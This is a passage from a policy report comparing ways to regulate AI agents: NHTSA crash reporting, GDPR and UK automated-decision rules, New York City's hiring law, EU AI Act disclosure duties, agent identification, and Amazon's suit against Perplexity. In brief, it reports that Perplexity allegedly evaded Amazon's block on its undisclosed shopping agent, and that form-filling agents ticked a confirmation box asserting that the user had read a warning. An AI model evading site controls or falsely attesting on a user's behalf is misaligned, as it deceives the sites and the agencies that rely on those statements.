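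The group thinks NHTSA's estimate of 3,704 SAE Level 2 reports a year is too low. It also thinks the number of reports is the wrong way to measure the burden, because companies must examine every crash they hear about to find the reportable ones. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year under an older reporting scheme. Not all of these claims involved driver assistance, but they give an idea of how much companies have to review. The group also wants to shorten the engagement window from 30 seconds to 5, as in a UN regulation that applies in Europe.

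The group's point about scale is sound and applies to agents too. A threshold that covers a few unusual products when a law passes may cover ordinary ones a few years later. This would have happened to a rule starting at L4 once Claude Code's default moved close to that level. The group's claim that other sources would fill the gap is weaker. It names the older scheme as one such source, but according to NHTSA, those reports arrive quarterly and only after someone alleges a defect, and they don't identify which vehicles have SAE Level 2 systems.

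Consumer Reports supported the renewal and objected mainly to secrecy. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports thinks the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. It also cites its January 2026 survey, in which 89% of Americans wanted companies to report collisions of self-driving vehicles. Because the question was about self-driving vehicles, the result is weak evidence of public support for reporting at SAE Level 2.

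State motor vehicle administrators worry more about small crashes. Their association, AAMVA (2026), argues that a pattern of minor failures on one type of road can reveal a defect before anyone gets hurt. It fears that the order now misses cases where an automated vehicle failed to avoid a car that hit it. The order requires a monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000 or if the automated vehicle struck something or crashed alone. AAMVA believes both conditions must be met, so it overstates the gap, but its concern still holds for collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one and damage was $1,000 or less. NHTSA answers that, in its experience with thousands of reports, minor bumps seldom provide information it can act on.

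### What the reports led to

NHTSA says SAE Level 2 crash reports have informed "numerous" investigations, but it names none in its renewal notice. One public example is the investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that the agency opened in October 2024 after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Reports on automated driving systems also contributed to an investigation of the robotaxi company Waymo, which recalled about 1,200 vehicles in 2025 because its software had driven vehicles into gates, chains and similar barriers.

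The reporting requirement has also exposed companies that filed incomplete reports. In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay $1.5 million because its first reports on a crash in San Francisco omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA could establish the omission because there was other evidence of what happened. The agency routinely compares company reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

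These cases support the order as a way to find defects, but they are mixed evidence for varying the reporting duty by level of automation. A single reporting threshold for all systems from SAE Level 2 up would have covered the crashes that killed or injured pedestrians. But a rule limited to severe crashes would have missed Waymo's minor collisions with gates and chains.

### What carries over to software agents

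Several features of the order would work for agents. A law could name one scale and one edition of it, as NHTSA does. It could also base reporting on both the agent's level and a harmful event, so that providers of more autonomous agents report smaller losses. The threshold might be 10,000 euros for an L2 agent and 500 euros for an L4 or L5 agent. The provider of the status monitor, an L5 agent, would then have nothing to report as long as the monitor harmed nobody.

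The engagement rule is also useful because it depends on which system was active shortly before the crash, not on what the car could have done or who made the last movement. For an agent with several modes, it would use the mode that was on when things went wrong, so the whole product would not need a single level. It would also cover the form agent if the agent entered the wrong income and its user approved the form without noticing. A thirty-second window would make little sense here, so the window would have to be the whole task.

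Recognising the event is much harder. NHTSA defined a crash as a physical impact that causes damage or injury, so that companies would not have to make subjective judgments. If the invoice agent pays a forged invoice for 480 euros, the payment looks like any other. The company may discover the error at the next audit or never, and no police officer or passer-by will have seen it. A reporting duty that began only when the company learned of an error would miss many such cases, and the authority would have few outside records to compare with the reports.

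It is also less clear who should report an incident involving an agent. Even with cars, which usually have one driver and one maker, NHTSA used to get several reports of the same crash from vehicle makers, software developers and operators. It now generally requires only one of them to report. An incident with an agent may involve the developer of the model, the provider, the deployer who set the payment limit, and another agent that gave the instructions. The deployer sees the loss but may not know its cause, and the provider, which knows how the agent works, may not see the customer's accounts. NHTSA can serve its order on 106 named companies. An authority could do the same with large providers of agents, but hardly with every business that deploys one.

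The biggest difference between cars and agents is how much the possible harm varies. Any car at speed can kill someone, so the possible harm is roughly the same at SAE Level 2 and SAE Level 4, and NHTSA can vary the reporting duty by level. Agents vary in both autonomy and possible harm, so a law that exempted L1 agents, as the order exempts SAE Level 1 cars, would never require the bank to report a faulty score from the credit assistant.

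## Notice duties that depend on whether a human takes part in the decision

Data protection law can apply to the credit assistant even though it is only at L1, because the legal test concerns the decision about the applicant rather than the design of the agent. The EU, the UK and New York City all require disclosure when software decides about a person without enough human involvement. In effect, each rule uses a two-level scale based on whether a person takes enough part in the decision.

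### The EU's test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how it uses someone's personal data. For an agent, that is usually the deployer. Article 22 restricts automated decisions that meet three conditions:

1. Someone or something makes a decision about a person.
2. The decision is "based solely on automated processing". This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether they will repay a loan.
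3. The decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a ban, so it protects people even if they have never objected. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person have a human step in, give their view and contest the decision.

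Articles 13 to 15 add the disclosure duties. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. All three require the organisation to disclose that it uses automated decision-making, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences for the person. An online lender without loan officers therefore has to tell applicants when they fill in the form that software will decide, broadly how it uses their data, and that it may refuse them.

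If an officer really decides, the lender must still provide ordinary privacy information but doesn't have to give these extra explanations. Human involvement is therefore a trigger in the full sense, because it determines whether the duty exists.

### When a score is already a decision

The credit assistant does not necessarily escape Article 22 just because the loan officer decides. The CJEU rejected a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

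A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

If the Court had accepted that, nobody would have owed her an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court gave this gap as one reason for its ruling. It also reasoned that the term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and that the calculation was automated profiling. The score affected her significantly because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. So when a third party "draws strongly"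 on a score to decide about a contract, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

The ruling applies the test earlier in the process, when the score is produced. If no human takes part in that step, the decision can be solely automated even when a bank employee handles every application.

The Court did not say what share of cases makes reliance strong. Suppose 200 applicants score below a bank's guideline. The score is close to decisive if officers lend to only 4 of them, and clearly isn't if they read the files and lend to 80. A bank whose officers lend to 20 would have to guess whether its reliance is strong. The credit assistant is at L1 in all three cases.

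It also matters who produces the score. If an outside company runs the assistant and sells scores to the bank, the facts are close to those of SCHUFA. In the invented example, the bank runs the assistant itself and holds both the score and the file, so no gap in protection arises. The bank could argue that the ruling doesn't extend to scores it calculates for its own use. That argument would be weak if its officers simply follow the score, because guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities already require human oversight to be more than a token gesture. It would be much stronger if the officers weigh each case. The bank's duty to explain would then depend on how its officers use the score, which the provider of the assistant may know nothing about.

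The invoice agent is at L4 and mostly falls outside these notice duties. The GDPR protects people, and paying a company's invoice involves no decision about a person. A freelance photographer's invoice does contain personal data, and paying it settles a debt, which could count as a legal effect. But an agent that checks whether the invoice matches an order is evaluating the invoice, not the photographer. The agent would be evaluating people if the company let it reject invoices from those it judged likely to be fraudsters. A photographer who lost a month's income that way could plausibly invoke Article 22, although the agent would still be at L4.

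### How much a company has to explain

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which appeared to contradict the refusal.

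An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she needed the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU put more weight on whether she could understand the explanation. If a person asks, a company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to their data, however complex these are. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation satisfies that duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a bank could write that an applicant scored 540, that its guideline is 580, and that without last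 year's two missed payments the score would have been 600.

A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever granting it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

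A bank will find it harder to explain the procedure actually applied when it uses an agent instead of a fixed formula. A formula uses the same factors every time, but an agent may choose which records to fetch, so two applicants' scores can rest on different data. The bank would need a log of each run to explain a score. If a language model produces the score, the bank also can't reliably test the effect of a missed payment by removing it from the data and running the model once more, because the score may change for other reasons.

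The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a ban with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have had doubts too, since a draft of their first compromise text dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In late April 2026 the member states were discussing a second compromise, and the original wording of Article 22 was still in force.

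### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, do not apply retroactively. Under the amended *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

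The Act removed most of the ban, so organisations can now automate significant decisions more freely, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these automated decisions, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide a human review on request.

The reform therefore loosened the limits on automation but strengthened disclosure. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in a draft chapter, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), that the organisation has to explain the outcome of the individual case and that repeating its general privacy notice is not enough. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system found. In the EU, people usually have to ask for an explanation of their own case.

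Another draft chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes what counts as meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it can still change;
- consider the data and factors behind it;
- understand the system's logic and limits;
- have the authority and discretion to reach a different result.

Whether a human takes part is judged separately for each decision. Spot-checking some decisions doesn't count as human involvement in the others. Designing the system doesn't count either, because that happens long before any individual case comes up.

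The same chapter distinguishes a system's decision from a rule that a human set in advance. If a shop accepts only certain payment cards and its software rejects the others, the shop made the decision. By that reasoning, the invoice agent's 500-euro limit is the company's decision, and the agent only applies it.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, found that most employers said their tools only supported decisions. The evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated ones. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review all of them but concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button to reject the candidates.

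One recruitment process can therefore contain both kinds of decision. A manager reviews the successful candidates' answers, while software alone rejects the others, who have more reason to want an explanation. An employer that believes it is only using decision support will not send them one. The ICO dealt with a selection of employers, so its findings don't show how common this is, but it cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

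The ICO's criteria are not final. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and on 13 November the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the ICO has also asked companies to explain by 20 November how they handle automated decisions by AI agents. Their answers will inform a statutory code of practice. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also declare by regulation that a particular kind of human involvement is or isn't meaningful. Such regulations would remove some uncertainty, but a government could also use them to narrow the duty without passing a new Act.

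### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 has applied to employers in New York City since July 2023. Mayuga (2025), who heads the department that enforces the law, told the city council that employers may use an automated employment decision tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

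The audit compares how the tool treats groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity. Its main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

The law covers a tool only if employers use its output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The department's rules narrow that phrase, which sounds broader than the EU's "solely", to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

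The second situation makes coverage depend on how an employer describes its own process. Suppose a tool's score counts for 40% of a hiring decision and the interview for 60%. The interview weighs more, so the law doesn't apply. If the employer splits the interview into two criteria of 30% each, the score becomes the heaviest criterion and the law applies, even though the score still counts for 40%. Most employers probably don't use explicit weights, which gives them more room to conclude that they are exempt.

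### Why silence is impossible to interpret

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the disclosures required by the law, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

Those numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have concluded that the tool's score doesn't weigh enough in its decisions for the law to apply, or may be violating the law. The share of covered employers that published their audits could be anywhere from under 5%, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 that posted audits. Nobody outside the companies can narrow that range. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance".

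The audits that employers did post are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nearly all showed impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The tools may be that even-handed, or the published audits may overrepresent good results, because an employer with a bad result has an incentive to conclude that its tool is exempt or to stop using it.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company blog post, reports that the department found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The post also says that when the auditors made 12 test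 calls about the law to the city's complaint line, staff routed only three correctly.

The department received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. This is weak evidence of compliance, because candidates who never get a notice have little reason to suspect that a tool scored them, so the employers that disclose least are the least likely to attract complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. More proactive reviews should help.

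A small change to the duty would help more. The city could require every employer above a certain size to publish a short statement saying whether it uses a covered tool, a tool it considers exempt (with the reason), or no tool. A missing statement would then be a violation, and the department could concentrate its checks on the claimed exemptions. Employers that use no tools would have extra paperwork, though one sentence a year is not much. Disclosure duties based on autonomy levels would need something similar. If only agents at L4 and above had to register, an agent's absence from the register could mean that it was at L3 or that its provider had ignored the law.

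### What two levels gain and lose against five

| | EU | UK | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | The same | Hiring and promotion |
| Human role that triggers the duty | None in the decision, or none in producing a score on which others rely strongly | None that is meaningful | The tool's output replaces human judgment, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions |
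| Main disclosure | The logic and consequences, with an explanation on request | The same, plus information about each decision | Advance notice and a published audit summary |

Tests of human involvement handle inattentive approval better than the five levels do. The ICO's draft counts careless approval as no involvement, whereas an agent stays at L4 however carelessly its user approves. The tests also apply to each decision separately, so an agent that handles some cases alone and refers others to a manager doesn't need a single level. And they can cover an L1 agent whose score decides someone's loan application.

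The line is no easier to draw with only two levels, because human involvement is a matter of degree, and "strongly", "meaningful" and "substantially" each mark a vague point on that scale. Two careful lawyers could easily disagree about whether an officer who spends two minutes on each file is meaningfully involved. L4 at least depends on whether the agent stops and waits, which an inspector can often check in the software.

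A single threshold also gives companies a stronger incentive to avoid the duties than the graded ones in the US crash-reporting order do. A bank whose officers are just involved enough to count as meaningful participants escapes all the disclosures specific to automated decisions. If the officers do their job, applicants have gained a safeguard worth more than a notice. But applicants can't tell whether the officers do it, and without a notice they may not even know that there was a score to ask about.

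Using only two levels also leaves out information that an authority could use. Under the UK test, a lender whose agent asks an officer for advice on difficult cases and a lender whose agent only requests a final signature could both count as having meaningful involvement. If an authority knew that the first agent was at L3 and the second at L4, it could check first whether the second lender's officers were reading what they signed.

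The biggest practical limit of these tests is that a provider can't apply them before selling an agent, because the result depends on how each customer's staff treat the agent's output. The tests therefore suit notices that a deployer gives to the people affected by its decisions, but not a register of products.

All three rules also cover only decisions about people. If engineers let the status monitor restart servers on its own, and it took a hospital's booking system offline for a day, none of these rules would require anyone to tell the patients that an agent caused the outage.

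## Telling people and websites that an agent is acting

People and websites may want to know that they are dealing with an agent while it is still acting, even if it makes no decisions about them. In the EU, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to give people this notice since 2 August 2026, but it does not require them to notify websites. Whether an agent identifies itself to websites depends mainly on technical conventions and contracts. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that did not identify itself.

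### The EU's duty to tell people

The provider must build the notice into the system's design. The company in the invoice example would have this duty if it had built its agent itself.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The system is an AI system. A traditional out-of-office reply isn't.
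2. The provider intends it to interact, so information or actions can pass in both directions. One message and one reply are enough, and the system may start the exchange.
3. The interaction is direct. If an employee uses an AI tool to help write to customers, the customers are dealing with the employee.
4. The other party is a human being. Exchanges between two programs don't count.

None of these conditions refers to an autonomy level. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but agents at any level from L1 to L5 can meet it. A chatbot that only answers questions therefore needs a notice. The status monitor is at L5 but needs none because it only writes a log.

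Human involvement does matter for the third condition. A message needs no notice if a person has properly reviewed it and sends it as the recipient's main contact, but having the chance to review it is not enough. If the invoice agent emailed suppliers and a manager approved each email without reading it, the suppliers would still be entitled to a notice.

The provider may omit the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are interacting with an AI. The Commission wants authorities to interpret this exception narrowly, so that it covers only cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. The exception does not apply merely because people generally know that chatbots exist. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies could pass for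 a person's does not.

The credit assistant probably needs no notice, because a trained loan officer knows that it is software. The applicant never interacts with it, so Article 50(1) does not entitle the applicant to a notice. From December 2027 at the earliest, a separate article will require deployers of high-risk systems that make decisions about people, or only help to make them, to inform those people.

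The guidelines are not binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) noted that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now lists 23 language versions and describes the guidelines as adopted. National authorities do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

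### Agents that email, call or fill in forms

Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's guidelines add that an agent must disclose the person on whose behalf it acts. A provider could contest that addition in court, but it is sensible, because a supplier who receives a question about an order needs to know which company is asking.

Providers often can't predict whom their agents will contact. In that case they must design the agent to disclose itself whenever it is reasonably likely to meet a person, including someone who represents a company. The agent should also remind its own user that it is an AI at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

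Suitable notices under the guidelines include an AI label at the top of an agent's email and an announcement by a voice agent at the start of a call. A distinctive tone is not enough by itself, nor is the word "assistant" or a sentence in the terms and conditions. One notice is usually sufficient, but some agents, such as those that give financial advice, are likely to need reminders. Any system must also disclose what it is when asked.

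It is less clear whether a notice is required when an agent fills in a form. The Commission's examples of what agents do for their users include bookings, correspondence, contracts and purchases, but not applications. When the form agent enters data on the benefits agency's website, it has no exchange with anyone there, and a clerk reads the result later, so the agency is probably not entitled to a notice. The clerk would be entitled to one if they emailed a question about the applicant's rent and the agent answered by itself.

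Article 50(2) separately requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The Commission exempts browser actions and short sequences of letters or numbers, so a name or an income figure needs no mark. A paragraph the agent writes about why the household needs help might need one. People can't see these marks, so the marks don't replace the notice to people.

### How an agent can identify itself to a website

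The simplest method is the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with every request to state its name and version. A provider can put its agent's name there, and the website can then apply its rules for agents. But any program can send any text, so the string doesn't prove what sent it, and the method works only for agents whose providers want websites to recognise them.

Providers can also publish the IP addresses from which their agents connect, so that websites can check each visitor's address against the list. An address is harder to fake because the website sends its reply to it. A match shows that the request came through the provider's network, but not which customer's agent sent it or what the customer wanted. The method fails when an agent works through a browser on its user's computer, because the request then comes from the user's address.

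Signed requests provide better evidence. The usual standard is HTTP Message Signatures, or RFC 9421, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The provider creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, for example on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software selects the parts to protect, such as the website's name, the page address and the type of request. It adds the time and a reference to the key.
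3. The software computes a signature from this text with the private key. It sends the signature together with a list of the parts it covers.
4. The website looks up the public key, assembles the same text from the request it received, and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a protected part, the check fails.
5. The website rejects signatures that are too old. If each one contains a number for single use, it can also reject copies.

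A valid signature proves that someone with the provider's private key signed the parts of the request it covers, but it doesn't protect the other parts. If the form agent's signature covered only the agency's name and the time, a thief who copied it could attach it to a different application until it expired. To protect the answers, the signature must also cover a digest of the form, a short code that changes whenever the contents change.

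Even a signature over the whole form can't show whether the applicant read it or whether the agent is at L1 or L5, and a visitor without a signature isn't necessarily human. If the agent runs on a user's computer, anyone who controls that computer may be able to copy a signing key stored on it. The provider can instead keep the key on its own servers and sign each request there, but then it learns which pages its users visit.

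### Agent identifiers

A signature identifies whoever holds the key, usually a company. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed making more information available through agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier would show that an agent is involved in an interaction and which agent it is, and could be linked to details such as its developer. They also warned that collecting such information could harm privacy and concentrate power.

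In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving each instance of a system, such as one chat session, its own ID, much as each aircraft has its own registration as well as a model name. If an agent caused damage, an investigator could use the ID to find the session responsible and learn whom to contact to stop it. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most justified where AI could have a large impact, such as by making payments or contacting people. By that criterion, the invoice agent has a stronger need for an ID than the status monitor, even though the monitor is more autonomous.

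*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses who authorised the agent. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two protocols that let people log in to one service with an account from another. A user would issue credentials that identify the user and the agent and limit what the agent may do. The benefits agency could then verify that the applicant had authorised this agent to submit an application, but it still could not verify that the applicant had checked the answers.

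An IETF working group is developing Web Bot Auth, a way for automated visitors to identify themselves to websites with signed requests, and OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent. The European Commission recommends that agents disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible. It suggests using the EU's digital identity wallets, which could store attestations of an agent's identity and authorisations. None of these measures is legally required. The AI Agent Index found that most providers have no documented default of telling people they are dealing with AI.

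### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon.

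Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon installed a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity evaded it with an update within 24 hours. The complaint also alleges that a Perplexity executive denied that Comet was "agentic", despite the company's marketing. A disclosure law that covered only "agentic" or highly autonomous products would encourage similar denials.

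Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Its central complaint was that Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Amazon describes this as trespass with code instead of a lockpick, while Perplexity calls Amazon's legal threats bullying and a danger to user choice (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Perplexity later argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

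In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that its Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

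At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung thought much depended on the right analogy. Stockopedia reports that one possibility was that the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. On 4 August the court instead considered the assistant a tool, with the user as the one accessing Amazon, and lifted the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as referring to a person. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals for using an AI browser.

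The ruling is narrow. The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Ropes & Gray add that the court left open whether greater autonomy or a different technical design would change the result. The design seems more likely to matter. If Comet began reordering groceries every week without a prompt, but still through the customer's browser, it would be more autonomous but would remain a tool on the customer's computer. If Perplexity's own servers contacted Amazon, the main fact behind the ruling would no longer hold, even if the customer approved every purchase.

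On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The allegation could matter if it concerns which computers contacted Amazon.

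The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. One of its objections was that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Another was that Muse appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says the assistant can't see passwords.

### Whether a user's software must identify itself

The appeals court decided who accesses a website and did not rule on whether an agent has to identify itself. But its reasoning supports the view that an agent is simply the user's software. Customers already use password managers to fill in login pages and screen readers to read them aloud without having to tell the shop, and they are still the ones who place the order and owe the money.

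Amazon says businesses that offer to buy from others on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect a refusal. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants. The comparison fits Comet poorly, because Comet works inside the customer's existing account, while a delivery app takes orders on its own platform. Amazon argued more convincingly in its request for a rehearing, summarised by MLex (2026), that website owners should be able to set the terms of entry because they bear some of the damage when agents misbehave.

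Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. This may reduce its sales, but customers have no duty to look at recommendations, so they have no duty to disclose that software is skipping them. A large number of mistaken orders would be a better reason for disclosure, because they would harm the shop and other customers.

The value of disclosure to a website depends largely on what the website relies on. A shop selling batteries relies on the buyer's authority to pay, which is the same whether the buyer or an agent clicks, so disclosure would not correct any mistaken belief. A benefits agency may rely on the applicant having read a warning about false statements, and its form may ask them to confirm that they have. In Propel's informal test, both agents ticked such a box themselves, which made the statement false unless the applicant had read the warning separately.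 Disclosure would correct the agency's mistaken belief in that case.

If the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be breaking its terms. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. He worries that people could face legal trouble unless they check every website's terms before visiting. Users would be less exposed to such claims if the law made providers responsible for identifying their agents.

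### What a benefits office needs to know

If an applicant reads the application that the form agent completed, corrects two answers and approves it, the benefits office has little need to know about the agent when it decides the case. The applicant has checked the facts and takes responsibility for them, as they would if a relative had typed the answers.

The office could still use the information to trace errors. Say it receives 10,000 applications, of which one agent prepared 2,000. A wrong phone number appears in 3% of the agent's applications (60 errors) and 0.5% of the others (40 errors). If the agent's applications were marked, the office would notice that a fifth of the applications contained three-fifths of the errors, and it could ask the provider to fix the agent.

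If nobody checked the form, the office has a much stronger reason to know that an agent filled it in. Some answers may be guesses, and the applicant could lose money or be accused of fraud over a statement they never saw. This reason depends on whether anyone checked the form, and the agent's level is a poor guide to that. The form agent stays at L4 even if its user approves everything without reading it, while a careful user of an L5 version might later read the saved application and correct it.

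Before making a decision, the office could send the income and household figures to the applicant's phone and ask them to confirm. A confirmation page on its website wouldn't be enough, because the agent might click through that too. Some people would confirm without reading, and the office would need another way to reach people without phones. Still, this would prevent more errors than a label alone, and it would also help applicants whose relatives had filled in the form.

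Disclosure is less effective against fraud, because someone who files false claims in other people's names will probably use an agent that doesn't identify itself. Signed requests would help indirectly by letting the office set aside known agents and concentrate on unidentified automated traffic. One drawback is that a detection system could mistake people with unusual browsers or assistive software for undeclared agents.

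The loss of privacy depends on what the identifier contains. To trace errors, the office needs the agent's name, its version and perhaps a number for that one application. A permanent identifier for each user would be much more intrusive, because websites that shared their records could use it to link the same person's benefits application, pharmacy orders and job search.

Accessibility is the main argument against letting public offices block agents. A person who can't use a mouse or struggles with official language may depend on an agent, so a ban would exclude that person too. Even a mark disclosing the agent could do harm if clerks treated marked applications as suspicious. A law that required the mark should therefore forbid the office from refusing or delaying an application because of it.

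For private websites, the hardest problem is that agents that identify themselves are easier to block. Perplexity had an obvious business reason to refuse the user-agent string, and Amazon had one to demand it. If agents had to identify themselves and sites could block them freely, a large shop could keep out every agent except its own. But letting all agents enter anonymously would leave small sites with little defence against a faulty one. A compromise would require agents to identify themselves but let dominant platforms refuse them only for reasons, such as security, that the platforms also apply to their own agents. This would restrict a shop's freedom to choose its partners, so the case for imposing the rule on shops is weaker than for imposing it on a benefits office, whose applicants usually can't go elsewhere.

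## Filing, registration and incident reporting rules for AI

The EU, China and the United States have adopted or proposed rules that require companies to register AI products, file documents about them or report incidents to an authority. These duties depend on a system's purpose, the sector it works in or the computing power used to train its model. None depends on an agent's autonomy level, though autonomy plays a smaller role in several of the texts.

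### Registration under the EU's AI Act

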